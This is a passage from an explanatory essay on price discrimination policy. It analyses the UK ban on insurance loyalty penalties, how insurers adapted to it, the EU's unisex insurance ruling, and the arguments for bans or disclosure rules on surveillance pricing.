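After the ban, the price gap between new and long-standing customers roughly halved in home insurance, from £95 to £49. In motor insurance it grew from £21 to £109, with new customers paying more. Long-standing motor customers are much less likely to claim, yet before the ban they paid nearly as much as new customers. The amount insurers expected to earn from a policy used to rise steeply with the number of years a customer had stayed, but after the ban it rose only slightly. The wider price gap therefore doesn't show that the rule made motor insurance less fair.

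Prices were rising for other reasons too. Repairs became more expensive, and the expected cost of claims on home policies rose by 49%. The ban applied to all insurers, so Chan and colleagues couldn't compare insurers subject to it with insurers that weren't. They instead compared groups of policies with heavy price walking before the ban with groups that had little. If prices fell more, or rose less, in the first set after January 2022, the ban is a plausible cause.

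By this method, the ban lowered motor prices by an average of £6.63 a policy, a little over 1%, with a margin of error from £0.68 to £12.59. Across about 28 million policies a year, this saves customers around £185 million annually, or £1.6 billion over ten years. The FCA had predicted savings of £2.5 billion in motor insurance and £1.7 billion in home insurance, where Chan and colleagues found no significant effect on average prices.

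Competition may be one reason for the difference. The ten largest companies held about 65% of the motor market and about 80% of the home market in 2022. That would fit Yang and colleagues' model, in which a limit on the loyalty penalty works best when competition is intense.

However, if the ban made every insurer less keen to win new customers, prices would rise across the market, including on policies that had never involved price walking. That rise would cancel out when the two sets of policies are compared. The £6.63 is therefore an estimate of how the ban affected some policies relative to others, and the effect on the market as a whole could be smaller or even in the opposite direction.

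Chan and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds of people gained. Customers who never switched presumably did best, and those who switched every year did worst. But the customers who never switched could be vulnerable people who found it hard to shop around or rich people who didn't bother to, and some people on low incomes had relied on the cheap introductory offers.

The effect on profits is also unclear. *The loyalty penalty ban* (Hussain, 2023), an article from the consultancy PwC, reports that many large insurers had lower or flat profits in 2022 and gave the ban as one reason. Rising repair costs also hurt them that year. Firms that volunteered figures said complying cost them £5 million to £6 million each at first, then about £1 million a year.

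### How insurers adapted

Coen and colleagues are more pessimistic about the same ban. They studied 8 million car insurance quote requests made on the price comparison website Compare the Market between 2019 and 2023. After the ban, customers who stayed with their insurer still paid 40% more than the cheapest price available to them.

Insurers did this partly by launching new products. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 existing customers paying £500 and wants to attract new ones at £400. Cutting the price of its existing policy would cost it £1 million in lost renewal income. If it instead launches a second, slightly different policy at £400, existing customers keep paying £500 unless they ask to move. The rule ties the renewal price to the new-customer price of the same product, and hardly any new customers will buy the old policy.

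The one-third of insurers with the most existing customers increased their number of products by 50% after the ban, while the others barely changed theirs. Policies with many existing customers also became much less likely to be the cheapest on the site. Chan and colleagues describe two versions of this strategy. An insurer can run several brands and price each one low in turn, or it can rename its existing policy "Gold" and sell a new "Bronze" one at a lower price. They found no sign that standard policies offered fewer features, but a quarter of the insurers they sampled sold no basic policies at all before 2024, so they could easily have missed a shift.

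The 40% figure probably overstates the harm. Some people stay with an insurer because they like its service or want features that the cheapest policy lacks. Even among people who bought through the website, only 43% chose the cheapest quote. Still, a rule that ended the loyalty penalty completely would presumably have narrowed the difference more.

Customers who rarely shop around also lost some of their introductory discounts. Coen and colleagues used customers' characteristics to predict how likely they were to search again a year later. Between 2019 and 2022, the cheapest quote rose about 6% more for a customer who was 10 percentage points less likely to do so. Such customers had become less valuable to insurers, who could no longer plan to raise their prices later. The increase came before the ban took effect, which makes sense if insurers expected the ban, though young drivers' insurance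 may also have become more expensive for other reasons.

Their model makes it possible to work out who wins and who loses. Two insurers compete for customers who each buy for two years. Some numbers, chosen only to illustrate it:

- 30% of customers renew without looking at other offers, and insurers can charge them up to £300 above cost.
- If everybody shopped around, competition would hold prices at £100 above cost.
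- Insurers value next year's income at 90% of this year's.

Without a ban, the insurers charge new customers £52 above cost to win the ones who will later pay £300 above cost. With a ban, everybody pays about £107 above cost. Over two years, a customer who never shops around pays £139 less under the ban, and one who always shops around pays £109 more. More customers always shop around than never do, so the average customer pays £35 more, and the insurers' profits rise.

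Different assumed numbers can reverse this result, particularly if insurers care less about next year's income. The model also assumes that firms can't launch new products, but it shows why a ban can fail to lower the average price. Insurers had been spending much of the extra money from loyal customers on discounts for new ones, and the ban stopped both the extra charges and the discounts. Chan and colleagues' estimate suggests that motor customers gained slightly overall, but nobody has yet measured the market-wide effect.

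### Unisex insurance in the EU

EU law has banned sex discrimination in the sale of goods and services since 2004, but it originally let countries exempt insurance. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2011. The ban has applied to insurance since 21 December 2012 (Oxera, *Risk based pricing*, 2018). Until then, young men had paid more for car insurance than young women because they made more and larger claims.

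This price gap reflected a difference in cost, so closing it meant that one group had to pay for part of the other's risk. Before the ruling, the British insurers' trade body, the ABI (2010), forecast that women under 25 would pay almost 25% more for car insurance and men of the same age about 10% less. If both ended up at the same price, the young men must have been paying nearly 40% more than the women. With pensions, men would lose from the change. Women live longer, so men had received a higher yearly income for the same savings. Most people who bought such a pension were men, and the ABI expected their income to fall by 2% or more.

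These were forecasts from an industry that opposed the change, and insurers found it hard to keep the prices equal. They can still use factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, if those factors predict risk in their own right. Suppose that young men cost £1,200 a year to insure and young women £800, and that half of young drivers are men. A unisex price would be £1,000. If the insurer learns that 80% of drivers in one occupation are men and 80% in another are women, it will charge £1,120 in the first and £880 in the second. Men would pay £1,072 on average and women £928, which restores 36% of the original gap without using sex to set prices.

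Insurers may also break the rule. Nearly 20,000 quotes collected from nine Italian car insurers years after the ban still depended directly on the driver's sex. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos or Ghana could pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. These gaps could be found because anyone can fill in an insurance form several times and change one answer. This kind of test is much harder when prices are based on a person's browsing history.

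Customers can undo part of a ban's effect by switching sellers. *Gender Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) cites a study of German health insurance by Huang and Sham. Women, who had cost more to insure, switched from insurers that had never priced by sex to insurers that now had to stop doing so. The insurers they joined then had more high-cost customers. The paper also reviews theoretical work on other insurance markets that mostly predicts such rules will make the market less efficient.

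A ban on pricing by willingness to pay doesn't create this problem. When the seller in the running example has to charge a single price, it serves the same number of customers at the same cost per unit, and no customer has to cover another's costs. The losses in the EU case are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if shops had to stop personalizing grocery prices.

### Bans, disclosure or neither

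Supporters of bans argue that shoppers lose bargaining power when a seller knows a lot about them. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers used to have some because they were essentially anonymous when a shop set its price. A ban could also give companies one less reason to collect data. Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes these prices as one product of a much larger trade in personal information. A city's ban may also affect shoppers elsewhere, because a company that has to change its system for eight million New Yorkers may change it for everyone.

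The UK result moderately supports bans. Price walking declined and insurers mostly complied. Chan and colleagues report that the breaches supervisors found were generally technical errors. Evidence from credit cards is also somewhat encouraging. Two studies cited by Coen and colleagues found that a US law restricting card companies' fees and interest rate increases lowered what cardholders paid and left them better off. But regulators with detailed data on individual customers enforced both rules, whereas a city that fines companies $1,000 per transaction first has to find out which transactions broke the law.

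The best argument for disclosure is that it keeps discounts for people who need them while exposing the price gaps that customers would punish. Customers need more than a label to spot those gaps. If sellers also had to show the range of prices they had charged for the product that week, customers could compare prices and see whether nearly everyone else got the same "discount". New York's label doesn't let them do either, and if every seller displays it, shoppers can't use it to find a better seller.

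Some people think neither is needed. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC announces inquiry into surveillance pricing* reports that in 2024 the FTC's Andrew Ferguson called charging different prices based on personal data "ancient and commonplace" in some industries. He was also concerned, though, about how much data companies now hold. Many of the companies critics name, such as Uber and Target, deny setting prices this way, and lawmakers are acting on little public evidence. Prosecutors can also use existing law against some abuses. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a case in which California prosecutors accused it of showing shoppers different prices in its shops and in the car park outside. Oxera argues that a regulator with a social aim should generally let insurers set prices freely and use incentives or a safety net to help the people who would lose out.

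That last argument is stronger for insurance, where prices follow risk, than for groceries or taxi rides. The lack of evidence is a weaker argument against a ban than it looks, because a company that doesn't personalize its prices would lose little under one. It would have to spend some money proving that it complies, and a badly drafted ban could discourage it from offering student or pensioner discounts.

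The choice between the two also depends on who would pay each price. If the lower price goes to poor people buying a necessity, a ban is likely to hurt them. If the higher price goes to people who are unlikely to go elsewhere, like the tenant with the new job or a driver who never checks other quotes, a ban on exploiting that is easier to justify. The UK rule was meant to protect such customers, but insurers found other ways to charge many of them more.

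The new state laws should make better evidence possible. New Jersey now forbids grocers to use personal data to set prices and Pennsylvania has no such ban, so researchers could compare what the same chains charge in similar towns on either side of the border. They would need the prices customers paid after coupons, because a seller that uses the exemption for discounts would show everyone the same shelf price but could give them different coupons.
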